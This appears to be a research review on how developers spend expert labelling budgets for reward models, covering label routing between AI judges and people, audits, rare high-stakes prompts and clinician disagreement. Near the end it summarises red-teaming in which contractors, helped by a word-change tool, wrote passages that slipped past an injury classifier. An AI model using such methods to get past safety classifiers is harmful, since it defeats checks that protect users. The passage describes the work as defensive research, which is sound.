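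Human annotation improved the reward model more when annotators followed a more thorough procedure. The model's score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and two responses, to 72.1 when they also had a description of the task and of what a good answer should contain, and to 74.2 with the full procedure, which required a web search for factual claims and had a language model run any code. The same annotators used each procedure on a different subset of the data, and the subsets alone could account for differences of up to 0.6 points, so the first improvement may be noise, but the last is too large to be. This is a reason for developers to pay experts to spend longer on fewer comparisons. At $125 an hour, ten minutes of checking costs about $21, roughly the same as five quick comparisons at $4 each.

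These ablations do not show that following the misses helped. The 2.3-point gain came from people checking a random sample of comparisons, and no version of the experiment had them check comparisons selected through the misses. The 0.9 points reflect better instructions for the language models at least as much as the choice of comparisons. The tests also covered only the first of the eight rounds, and the report does not describe the annotators as domain experts. Land and Bikel suspect that the final model may have seen some benchmark items in training. If it did, its high scores are weaker evidence for the whole method.

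The retrieval rule has two weaknesses. If a gold comparison has a wrong label or is a near-tie, the reward model may keep missing it, and each miss retrieves eight more comparisons like it. Uncertainty rules similarly kept selecting unanswerable questions about pictures. The retrieval rule also finds only errors that resemble something in the gold set. If that set contains no questions about drug interactions, the reward model can be wrong about all of them without triggering a retrieval. Error-driven annotation therefore needs to start from a broad sample.

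### Contested prompts or gaps in coverage

Contested comparisons probably produce most of the disagreements between a reward model and individual labels. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' analysis, 40% of the comparisons either did not improve a reward model or made it worse, which is close to the 39% of MultiPref comparisons on which annotators' preferences diverged. But many contested comparisons are near-ties or reflect differences in taste, which an expert label would not resolve.

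Nearly all the errors reward models make on RewardBench 2, by contrast, are on questions with checkable answers. But Malik and colleagues deliberately chose such questions and were cautious with safety prompts on which users might disagree, so the benchmark cannot show how often reward models fail on contested prompts.

The case for using labels to improve coverage is stronger when errors are measured by the damage they do to the trained model. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, the highest-scoring reward models lost their advantage when prompts were mismatched, and over-optimization comes from responses that the labels did not cover well. The over-optimization studies may exaggerate the contrast between poor coverage and contested prompts, because a gold reward model's preferences are consistent, so contested prompts cannot do harm. Still, new labels can fix gaps in coverage.

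That favours spending most error-driven labels on high-scoring outputs of the current model and on categories with few labels. Some should also go to contested prompts where the dispute is likely to be factual, as in medicine or tax. The right share for these depends on how many of the reward model's misses are real mistakes, but none of these studies had domain experts sort misses by cause. Sorting 300 misses at $4 each would cost a developer $1,200.

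## Giving easy comparisons to AI and difficult ones to people

At a cent a label, an AI judge can label 50,000 comparisons for $500. Once a developer has those labels, an expert label is useful only to the extent that it is more accurate than the judge's. If experts are right 95% of the time and charge $4 a label, replacing the judge's labels adds nothing where the judge is also right 95% of the time. Where the judge is right 60% of the time, replacing its labels raises accuracy by 35 percentage points, so each additional correct label costs about $11. On a random sample where the judge is right 75% of the time, each additional correct label costs $20.

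Routing means deciding for each item whether an AI judge, a crowd worker or an expert supplies the label. It requires some sign, before the expert looks, that the AI label is probably wrong. Researchers have tried several signs, including conflict with a reward model, the kind of prompt, unfamiliarity and variation in the judge's scores. Tests of these signs used crowd workers, existing labels or a stronger AI judge, and none used professionals such as physicians or lawyers.

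### Correcting labels that a reward model opposes

One approach is to rank an AI judge's labels by how closely they match a reward model's predictions and have people check those that match least. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), short for "reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback", builds a full training procedure around this idea.

The AI judge, GPT-4o, labels every comparison using a description of the task and the criteria for a good answer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model is trained on those labels and then scores both responses in each comparison. The reward gap is the score of the response GPT-4o picked minus the score of the other. As in Wang, Zheng and colleagues' search for wrong labels, a negative gap marks a label that conflicts with the others.

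Ranking the comparisons from the largest gap to the smallest gives a falling curve with two bends. In a set of 1,000 comparisons, for example, the gap might fall quickly from 6 to 2 over the first 200, slowly to 0.5 over the next 600, and quickly again to −4 over the last 200. The first bend, at a gap of 2, is the "elbow", and the labels before it are mostly right. The second, at 0.5, is the "knee", and the labels after it are much less reliable.

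The reflection point has the same gap as the elbow but with the sign reversed, here −2. Beyond it, the reward model's scores contradict the labels as strongly as they agree with the labels before the elbow, so RLTHF reverses the contradicted labels without human review. People start labelling at the reflection point.

A new reward model then trains on the human labels and on AI labels from the top of the ranking, stopping some way before the knee. Each human label appears four times in the training data so that the far more numerous AI labels do not outweigh the human ones. This model produces a new ranking, people label another batch, and the cycle repeats. These rounds use a random quarter of the dataset, and the last reward model relabels the rest.

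Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. On TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model with DPO on the relabelled data. On HH-RLHF, an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% when all the training labels were human. On TL;DR, the figures were 62.3% and 60.2%.

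Six per cent of HH-RLHF is still about 9,700 comparisons. At $4 each, they would cost $39,000, compared with $644,000 for the whole dataset. A developer with 2,500 labels could complete about one and a half rounds. That might be enough to get much of the benefit. In a test that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, the first two rounds raised accuracy from 75.0% to 82.7%, and three more raised it to 87.7%.

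### How much of the gain came from selection

With the same number of human labels, RLTHF raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as labeling randomly chosen comparisons did on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. Random correction is bound to achieve little here, because if a quarter of the AI labels are wrong, replacing a random 6% of all the labels corrects only 1.5% of the dataset.

But the random version also trained on every AI label and used each human label only once. When Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues removed filtering and repetition from RLTHF but kept targeted selection, five rounds of human labels improved accuracy by only 0.8 points on HH-RLHF and 1.3 on TL;DR, so selection achieved little by itself. Random human labels might also have done much better with filtering and repetition, but they didn't test that combination.

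The experiment collected no new human labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels in the existing datasets, then reversed the labels that contradicted its predictions (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR). They treated the resulting set as the correct human answers. DPO did work better with the reversed labels, with a win rate on HH-RLHF of 55.7%, compared with 51.0% for the originals.

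These labels never conflict with the reward model, though, because it was used to clean them. Every comparison has a single right answer that a reward model can learn, and the simulated annotator always gives it. Real annotators are likely to make most of their mistakes on the comparisons that RLTHF selects. If the AI labels on those comparisons are 40% accurate, a perfect annotator raises their accuracy by 60 percentage points. Annotators who are right 66% of the time, the rate at which the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study matched the majority pick, would raise it by only 26.

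The automatic reversals are a further risk for high-stakes prompts. Suppose GPT-4o usually favours detailed answers but correctly prefers a short refusal to a detailed, dangerous answer about a drug dose. A reward model that has learned to favour detail may score the dangerous answer so far above the refusal that the label falls beyond the reflection point. RLTHF would then reverse the correct label without sending it to a pharmacist for review.

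### Choosing by the kind of prompt

A router can also use the prompt's topic. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a method from the research institute Ai2 that searches for the best mix of human and AI labels for a whole dataset. Ai2 built the MultiPref dataset for this purpose, with labels from crowd workers and GPT-4.

The researchers made many versions of the dataset, each with a different set of comparisons labelled by people. They trained a reward model on each version and scored it on RewardBench. They then fitted a regression that predicts this score from counts of the human-labelled comparisons with various features, such as a long prompt or two similar responses. They could then estimate the scores of many other mixes without training a reward model on each, and choose the mix with the highest predicted score.

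The regression is quadratic, so the benefit of human labels on one kind of prompt can shrink or reverse as the number of labels grows. For example, if the predicted score is 70 + 0.004n − 0.000001n², where n is the number of complex prompts that go to people, the score peaks at 74 when n is 2,000 and falls back to 70 when n is 4,000.

On MultiPref, a mix of AI labels and about 37% human labels produced a better reward model than human labels alone. Miranda reports similar results on other preference datasets. Prompts of moderate safety concern or moderate complexity gained most from human labels, possibly because an AI judge can handle the simple prompts, while the most complex ones are at least as hard for people as for the judge.

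That explanation depends on who the people are. Crowd workers may add little on a complicated question about drug interactions because they don't know the answer, but a pharmacist might add a great deal. The result is a good reason to keep the hardest prompts from crowd workers, but not from experts. RewardBench also mostly rewards choosing answers that are clearly better, so a higher score doesn't show that the mix better represents people's opinions on the 39% of MultiPref comparisons where annotators' preferences diverged.

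The difference between 37% and RLTHF's 6% is weak evidence of which router is more efficient. Ai2's researchers looked for the mix with the best predicted score, not the fewest human labels, and they used unaltered labels from real people.

### Asking a stronger judge first

A developer can place a stronger AI judge between a reward model and an expert. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 6,766 human-labelled comparisons and sent its uncertain cases to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

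Their model estimates a reward gap g and an uncertainty u, which is at least 1 and grows as a comparison becomes less like the training data. The model divides g by u before predicting which response people would prefer. If u is above a threshold, the router sends the comparison to DeepSeek-R1.

Familiar near-ties therefore don't go to the judge. With g = 0.1 and u = 1.05, the prediction is close to 50%, but the model was trained on many similar comparisons and a judge would probably add little. With g = 3 and u = 1.5, the prediction is 88% in favour of one response, but the comparison is unfamiliar. At a threshold of 1.3, only the second goes to the judge. Houlsby and colleagues' measure makes the same distinction between a gap in the model's knowledge and a stable split of opinion.

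The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent, when the router sends the most uncertain comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 and when it sends the same number chosen at random.

| Share sent to the judge | All categories, by uncertainty | All categories, at random | Safety, by uncertainty | Safety, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 87.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| 9% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 89.8 | 89.5 |
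| 24% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| 43% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| All | 92.3 | 92.3 | 91.1 | 91.1 |

Sending the judge the most uncertain 43% of comparisons achieved most of the improvement possible with this judge. On the harder RM-Bench, sending the most uncertain 44% raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%. Random routing reached 77.1%, and using the judge for every comparison reached 88.1%.

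The safety results are less encouraging. On RewardBench, even with 43% of all comparisons going to the judge, uncertainty routing improved safety accuracy by only 0.6 points, while random routing improved it by 2.2. Some of this difference must be chance, since random routing did better than using the judge for everything. But the average improvement from uncertainty routing came almost entirely from other categories. On RM-Bench, uncertainty routing did slightly better than random routing on safety.

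The uncertain comparisons also took the judge longer. The test took 540 seconds when the judge received 24% of comparisons, chosen by uncertainty, and about as long when it received 43%, chosen at random. Choosing by uncertainty still scored higher, at 90.6% against 89.1%. Experts would probably also need longer for the cases a router sends them, so a budget based on average comparisons will be too low.

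Xu, Lu and colleagues next used the routed labels in reinforcement learning. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the trained model's win rate was 28.1% without routing, 28.5% with 17.5% of comparisons routed at random, and 29.8% with 18.3% routed by uncertainty. Better labels on a benchmark again led to only a modest improvement in the language model.

The study tests routing only to AI, although its researchers suggest human annotators as another destination. Its main lesson for an expert budget may be that many of a small reward model's errors don't need an expert, because a stronger AI judge corrects them for a cent or two. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a production system for online shopping data with three levels. Some items get only a quick AI label, others get an AI label with step-by-step reasoning, and people review those for which both kinds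 of label look unreliable.

### A narrow margin and an unsteady score

Many developers would use a simpler signal and send experts the prompts where the AI judge's top two scores are close. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. GPT-5 scored four responses to each prompt from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring response was selected.

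The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores that came with the data, but picking the winner by those scores achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picks would have. Much of the correlation came from recognising that all the responses to some prompts were worse than all the responses to others. That doesn't help with choosing among four responses to the same prompt, where the correlation was 0.27.

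Landesberg then asked which prompts would benefit most from replacing the judge's choice with the response that had the highest reference score. The expected benefit, which is the value of a label to the decision, is the chance that the judge is wrong multiplied by the average loss when it is. The margin between the top two scores was almost uncorrelated with the benefit (−0.03). When a quarter of the prompts could get the better choice, the average quality of the selected responses was 0.795 if those prompts were chosen at random and 0.796 if they had the narrowest margins. It would have been 0.834 with perfect knowledge of where the better choice would help.

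Part of the explanation is that a judge may prefer one response by a wide margin because it is clearly better, as on an easy prompt, or because of a superficial feature, as can happen on a hard one. In the second case, the judge's mistake tends to be serious. A wide margin thus makes errors less likely but more serious, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

The test also put margins at an unusual disadvantage. GPT-5 gave only about 20 different scores, and in a 500-prompt subset the top two scores were equal for 99% of prompts, so the margin was almost always zero and could not be used to rank them. The result is a good reason not to route by the margin between coarse scores, but it is weaker evidence against a finer measure.

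Repeating the judgement worked better. When GPT-5 scored each response five times, the spread of its scores correlated at 0.26 with the benefit. Asking it for a 95% interval around each score gave the same correlation, even though the intervals contained the right value only 74% of the time. Choosing a quarter of the prompts by interval width achieved 26% of the possible improvement over random choice, compared with 5% when choosing by the margin in the same subset. On a set of mathematics problems, the correlation fell to 0.13.

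If anything, prompts with a larger spread contained slightly fewer errors, but those errors did more harm. A developer who judged spread by how many errors it found would think it useless.

A correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in benefit, so most of the valuable prompts will still look ordinary. Stored scores, not a person, determined the better choice, so an expert's labels could give a different figure. Scoring each of four responses five times takes 20 calls to the judge instead of four. At half a cent a call, the 16 extra calls per prompt would cost $800 for 10,000 prompts, as much as 200 expert labels. Asking for an interval is cheaper because it only lengthens the judge's short answer.

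Landesberg's result is compatible with the success of uncertainty routing. Xu, Lu and colleagues deliberately measured unfamiliarity rather than the size of the gap. RLTHF uses a signed gap, which shows whether a reward model disagrees with the judge's label, whereas the margin between two scores from the same judge includes no assessment from a second model.

### Errors that never reach a person

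All these routers accept some AI labels, and no expert sees the mistakes among them. An AI judge that is wrong for a consistent reason, such as relying on an outdated drug guideline, will make those mistakes with confidence.

A reward model trained on the judge's labels can make this worse. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a dataset of 400,000 documents whose labels contain frequent, systematic errors because nobody had specified the boundaries between categories. Models trained on those labels learned the pattern of errors and assigned high confidence to the wrong labels. Automatic error detection therefore could not establish the error rate, and people had to review the documents.

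RLTHF can fail in the same way. If GPT-4o always accepted an outdated dose, the reward model would learn to prefer it, and those labels would fall before the elbow. People do check a sample from that region, but it is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most 161 comparisons on HH-RLHF. If the outdated dose appears in one comparison in 1,000, a sample of 161 has about a 15% chance of including it.

A second model can act as a critic. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi et al., 2025) used one model to label images and texts and another to estimate the probability that each label was wrong. People then reviewed the labels that the critic rated most likely to be wrong. On most datasets, models trained on the resulting labels performed within 2% of those trained entirely on human labels, with up to 90% less human work. Critics from a different developer were usually better than GPT-4o at finding GPT-4o's errors.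 But these were classification tasks that treated human labels as correct, so the results may not apply well to comparisons of two long legal answers.

A critic helps only with errors it does not share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. For each question, the majority answer from 100 people counted as correct.

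If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a panel of k judges is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, that is 2.2. Even an endless supply of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%. Some of the highest correlations were between models from different companies, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, so choosing judges from several companies did not solve the problem. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) likewise warns that, once some judges have voted, another with a different name may be little more than a copy.

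The nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. On the other 681 questions, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time, so disagreement among judges helps locate errors. Sending experts those 681 questions at $4 each would find about 251 errors at $11 apiece, while checking the unanimous answers would find 29 at $44 apiece. But experts would have to review two thirds of the questions, and a tenth of the errors, those in the unanimous answers, would remain.

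Some of the 29 may not be real errors, because Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, and the majority is not always right. But the correlation was no lower on 1,000 comparisons from RewardBench, where the answers are more clear-cut. There the nine judges were worth 2.0 independent votes, and the panel scored 92.7%, compared with 95.5% for its best member. People share mistakes too, but less than these models did. By a rough estimate, ten human answers to the sentence questions were worth four to six independent votes.

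*Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes a more formal method, which decides when to trust which AI judge and guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people. The guarantee is useful for average agreement but does not protect rare categories. If 1% of the accepted comparisons concern drug doses and the judge gets every one of them wrong, overall agreement falls by at most one percentage point.

### Auditing a random share

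To find out what a router misses, a developer has to have experts check a random sample of the labels it trusts. Checking only the doubtful ones is misleading, as Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. Suppose an AI judge is confident about 80% of its labels, of which 5% are wrong, and doubtful about the rest, of which 40% are wrong. The overall error rate is 12%, but an audit of only the doubtful labels would find a 40% error rate and miss all the confident errors.

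Choi and colleagues divide the labels into bands by the model's stated confidence, draw a random sample from each band, and weight each band's result by its share of the total. The estimate is valid even if the confidence figures are badly wrong, because the method uses them only to form the bands.

They tested this on a benchmark with an answer key, using 200 checks to estimate the accuracy of a model that was right 80.5% of the time. With the checks divided in proportion to the size of each band, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points. With equal numbers from each band it was 4.6 points, because this moved checks from large bands to small ones. A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of 2.8 points, so dividing the pool into bands helped only a little. A developer without good confidence figures therefore loses little by sampling at random from the whole pool.

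An AI judge rarely reduces the number of human labels an audit needs. In principle, a developer can measure how often a judge accepts right and wrong answers, then correct its results. If the judge accepts 90% of right answers, 30% of wrong ones and 78% of all answers, the model's true accuracy is (0.78 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 80%. But measuring the first two rates also takes human labels. Choi and colleagues found that this method needed fewer human labels than checking the model directly for only six of 56 pairs of a model and a judge. On a second benchmark, with images, they found no such pairs.

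An audit can also share its labels with the router. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, give every item some chance of human review and a higher chance where the human label is harder to predict. Let m be the predicted chance that an AI label is wrong and π the chance that an expert checks it. Let R be 1 if the expert does check it and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. A standard estimate of the error rate, on which their method builds, is the average over all labels of

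m + (R / π) × (Y − m)

Suppose every confident label has a predicted 2% chance of being wrong, and experts check a random 5% of these labels. Each unchecked label contributes 0.02 to the estimate. A checked label contributes −0.38 if it is right and 19.62 if it is wrong. If 9% of the labels are wrong, the expected average is 0.09, which matches the true error rate despite the poor prediction. Better predictions make the estimate more precise, but it is valid even when they are poor. It fails only if some labels have no chance of review, as when a router sends experts only the doubtful cases.

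The full method also lets the developer stop collecting labels whenever the estimate is precise enough. On Chatbot Arena data, it needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best alternative. But being able to stop at any time requires more labels. If the developer fixes the sample size beforehand, a simple random sample of 385 gives an ordinary 95% interval of the same width.

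*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes a small audit of this kind on a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. Language models reviewed the tasks in two rounds. Experts settled the 107 cases on which the rounds disagreed, and reviewers who could not see the earlier labels checked 90 of the 1,400 on which the rounds agreed. These reviewers changed two labels, both in a group of 149 tasks that the audit had sampled more heavily, so the weighted estimate was only about 12 wrong labels in all 1,400. The 65 checks outside that group found no errors, but that result is roughly compatible with an error rate of up to 4.5% there, or more than 50 further wrong labels.

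Suppose a router classifies 40,000 comparisons as easy and sends them to AI for labeling. Experts could check a random 400 of the labels for $1,600. If they found 36 errors, the error rate would be 9%, give or take 3 points, which means about 3,600 of the 40,000 labels would be wrong. The developer could read the 36 to see what they have in common and change the router to send similar comparisons to people. If the experts found no errors, there could still be almost 300 among the 40,000, and all of them could concern drug doses.

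## Rare high-stakes prompts

A random audit can miss a dangerous kind of prompt entirely. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, or one in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If experts label 5,000 random messages, the chance that none of them shows such signs is

(1 − 0.0001)^5,000 ≈ 0.61

At $4 a label, finding one would cost $40,000 on average.

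Proving that a model is safe takes even more labels. If experts label n random messages and find no bad responses, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, because at that rate a sample of n messages would contain no bad responses only 5% of the time. To show that fewer than one message in 10,000 gets a bad response, experts would have to label about 30,000 messages and find no bad responses, which would cost $120,000. A model that mishandled half of all messages with signs of psychosis would still pass this test 22% of the time.

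The developer mostly wants to know how often the model fails on the rare prompts themselves. To show that this rate is below 1%, the developer needs to test 300 such prompts and find no failures, but a random sample would have to contain 3 million messages to include that many.

### Screening before the expert looks

A developer can have a classifier read every prompt and send experts only the ones it flags. The classifier's precision is the share of flagged prompts that are actually high-stakes, and its recall is the share of high-stakes prompts that it flags. At 20% precision, experts who label 5,000 flagged prompts will find about 1,000 high-stakes ones.

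A precision of 20% is hard to reach for something this rare. Suppose the classifier has 80% recall and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages. In every million messages, it will flag 80 of the 100 rare ones and about 10,000 ordinary ones, so its precision is 0.8%. To reach 20% with the same recall, it can wrongly flag only about 320 ordinary messages per million. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

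Screening also costs money. With 80% recall, the classifier must process 12.5 million messages to find 1,000 rare prompts. At a tenth of a cent per message, the price of a simple AI label, that costs $12,500. The 5,000 expert labels cost another $20,000, so each rare prompt costs about $33 in total.

The classifier would miss another 250 rare messages, about one in 50,000 of those it did not flag. If experts labelled 5,000 random unflagged messages, they would have only a 10% chance of finding one. The missed messages are also likely to differ from the rare messages it catches. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, which a classifier based on clinical words could easily miss.

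A second way of finding rare prompts, such as user complaints, gives a rough check on the classifier's recall. If complaints lead to 100 rare prompts and the classifier flagged only 60 of them, its recall is probably closer to 60% than 80%. The estimate will be too high if both methods tend to find the same obvious cases.

### Searching for examples

People can also search for rare cases themselves. Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, studied this for a company that kept advertisements off web pages with content such as hate speech. Depending on the category, between one page in 10,000 and one in 10 million was objectionable. They compared ordinary active learning with "guided learning", where people search for examples of each class. The published version is titled *Why label when you can search?* (2010).

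In their experiments, Attenberg and Provost simulated searching by drawing equal numbers of rare and common examples from data that already had labels. On six text datasets with 20 to 200 common examples for each rare one, classifiers generally improved much faster with guided learning than with uncertainty sampling, a committee rule or random choice. When they raised the ratio to 10,000 to one, neither uncertainty sampling nor random choice reliably found any rare examples in 10,000 draws.

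Uncertainty sampling fails here because a model tends to classify a rare example as ordinary with high confidence when it hasn't been trained on any of that kind. On a set of newsgroup posts, the classifier improved at first and then stalled. It was still classifying whole groups of rare posts with high confidence, so uncertainty sampling selected them only after the uncertain posts ran out.

Searching is worthwhile only if it is cheap enough. On the newsgroup posts, it gave about the same improvement per dollar as uncertainty sampling when finding an example cost eight times as much as labelling one. At that price, it worked better to search first and switch to uncertainty sampling once progress slowed than to use either method alone. In the company's work, where people actually searched, several hundred rare pages cost only about twice as much per page as ordinary labelling. At that ratio,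 if a label costs $4, a rare prompt would cost $8.

That estimate may be optimistic for language models. Anyone can search the web for hate speech, but conversations with a chatbot are private, so an expert may have to write prompts instead of finding them. The simulation also drew rare examples at random, while real searchers find the kinds they think of. Attenberg and Provost acknowledge this, and add that fixed filters such as key phrases are worse, because they bias the test data as well as the training data. *Tradeoffs in Sampling and Search for Early-Stage Interactive Text Classification* reports simulations in which searching helped a classifier get started on a rare class, but selecting documents non-randomly biased estimates of its performance. A developer who trains on prompts from a search therefore needs a separate sample to measure the result.

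### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to users in distress. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed by writing ideal responses, rating the safety of responses from different models and advising on the general approach.

The table gives OpenAI's estimates of how common each kind of conversation is and how much the responses improved. The clinicians compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o, an older model, on difficult conversations. The last two columns compare the new GPT-5 with the August version.

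| Sign in the conversation | Users in a week | Messages | Drop in undesired responses, rated by clinicians | Drop in real use | Automated test score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% | 65% | 27%, 92% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% | 65% | 77%, 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% | 80% | 50%, 97% |

The clinicians' ratings are the most direct evidence that responses improved. They cover more than 1,800 responses, including 677 in conversations about psychosis, mania and related problems. A random sample would need nearly 7 million messages to include that many at a rate of one in 10,000.

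The automated scores are a weaker guide. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers the same update, explains that the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance were built around cases that existing models handled badly. A large rise on such a test means the update fixed many known failures, but the model may still have others.

These results also do not show what effect the clinicians' labels had, because OpenAI changed its written guidance along with the model's training, and neither document reports the labels' effect separately. A developer cannot tell from these results whether another 1,000 ratings would have helped.

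The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so these prompts are contested as well as rare and high-stakes. If every response is either acceptable or unacceptable, and each clinician errs independently and equally often in both directions, then 74% agreement, the midpoint of that range, means that each clinician is right about 85% of the time.

Errors at that rate would make the test with 300 prompts unreliable. Even if every response were acceptable, a single clinician would reject about 45 of them. If two more clinicians then rated each rejected response, a majority would still reject about 12. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, the developer would need the clinicians to discuss and settle those cases, which takes longer than collecting more independent ratings. Discussion may also reveal that the clinicians disagree about good practice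 and that none of them has made a mistake.

### Disagreement among physicians in HealthBench

OpenAI drew on 262 physicians for HealthBench (2025), its benchmark of health conversations. In part of it, physicians judged whether a model's response met one of 34 "consensus criteria", such as whether it referred an emergency appropriately. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 of the physicians, to study disagreement among them.

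The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, although 94% had only two judgements. They disagreed on 25.8% of emergency referral cases. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and an AI grader.

Missing information was the clearest cause of disagreement. For 8,526 cases, physicians had separately decided as a group what kind of uncertainty the prompt contained. The physicians who judged the responses split on 28.0% of cases where the prompt was ambiguous or lacked context. They split on 13.4% where the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, almost the same as the 13.2% for prompts with no uncertainty. Physicians can evidently agree that a good answer should admit when the evidence is unclear.

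If filling in the missing information brought the first group down to 13.4%, the total number of splits would fall by about 30%. Borgohain and Mariathas did not test this, and the kind of uncertainty accounts for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Filling the gaps is also not always right, because real users often leave out their weight or other medicines, and a good response asks for them. Adding these details to the prompt would prevent the developer from testing whether the model asks.

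If developers could predict which medical prompts will divide physicians, they could buy extra opinions only for those, but for now the dependable way to find out is to pay for a second opinion. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement from features such as the length of the response and the wording of the criterion, and got an AUROC of 0.58, where guessing scores 0.5. Numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing. Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement, because consistent differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements.

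### Paying people to cause failures

Experts can also spend their time trying to make the model fail. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, with much smaller models than today's. One model continued short stories, and a classifier was supposed to block any continuation in which a character was injured. Contractors wrote passages that described injuries but that the classifier accepted as safe, and the researchers added these to its training data. For some of the work, the contractors had a tool that suggested word changes to lower the classifier's injury score.

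The training made new failures harder to find. The average time to find one rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. At $125 an hour, 26 minutes of searching costs about $54. The searchers were contractors without specialist training, so a physician looking for dangerous medical answers might be faster or slower.

To measure how reliable their classifier normally was, Ziegler and colleagues had people label 100,033 random passages, of which 2,447 described injuries. The classifier missed two of those 2,447 before adversarial training and two after it. With so few misses, even 100,000 labels were not enough to tell whether the training had made the classifier safer in ordinary use. Finding one such miss by labelling random passages at $4 each would cost about $200,000.

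The time needed to find a failure depends on who is looking, so it is an imperfect measure of how often the failure occurs. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases, while the researchers, using the same tool, found more blatant ones.

### Estimating how often failures will happen

A prompt that causes a failure may never occur in real use, so a developer also needs to estimate how often failures would occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this by sampling many responses to each test prompt or directly calculating the probability of a harmful one. A prompt that looks safe after one response may still produce a harmful response 0.1% of the time.

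Let p be the probability that the worst prompt in a set produces a harmful response. The method assumes that −ln p changes by the same factor each time the set becomes ten times larger. Suppose p is 0.01% for the worst of 100 prompts and 0.1% for the worst of 1,000, so −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.9, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should produce a harmful response about 2% of the time.

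Jones and colleagues tested this on requests, written by a language model, for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used only 900 prompts to forecast the probability for the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to tell a remote risk from a pressing one. But each forecast depends on just the ten most dangerous prompts in the test set, and it assumes future users will write the same sort of prompts.

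Another approach makes harmful responses more common, then corrects the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version of it. If the unsafe version gives a harmful response to a certain prompt 10% of the time, and each of those responses is 1,000 times less likely from the original model, the original's rate is 10% divided by 1,000, or one in 10,000. The method can estimate rates of about this size from 500 responses, whereas 500 responses sampled from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one.

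Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, reach rare failures in stages. They run a set of prompts, keep the ones with the most severe results, generate similar prompts and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, four stages reach behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000, which can take as few as 200 model responses. However, they studied only extremely long or repetitive responses, which a program can score without an expert. Their prompts also came from an artificial distribution, and they caution that the probabilities do not estimate how often users will encounter the behaviour.

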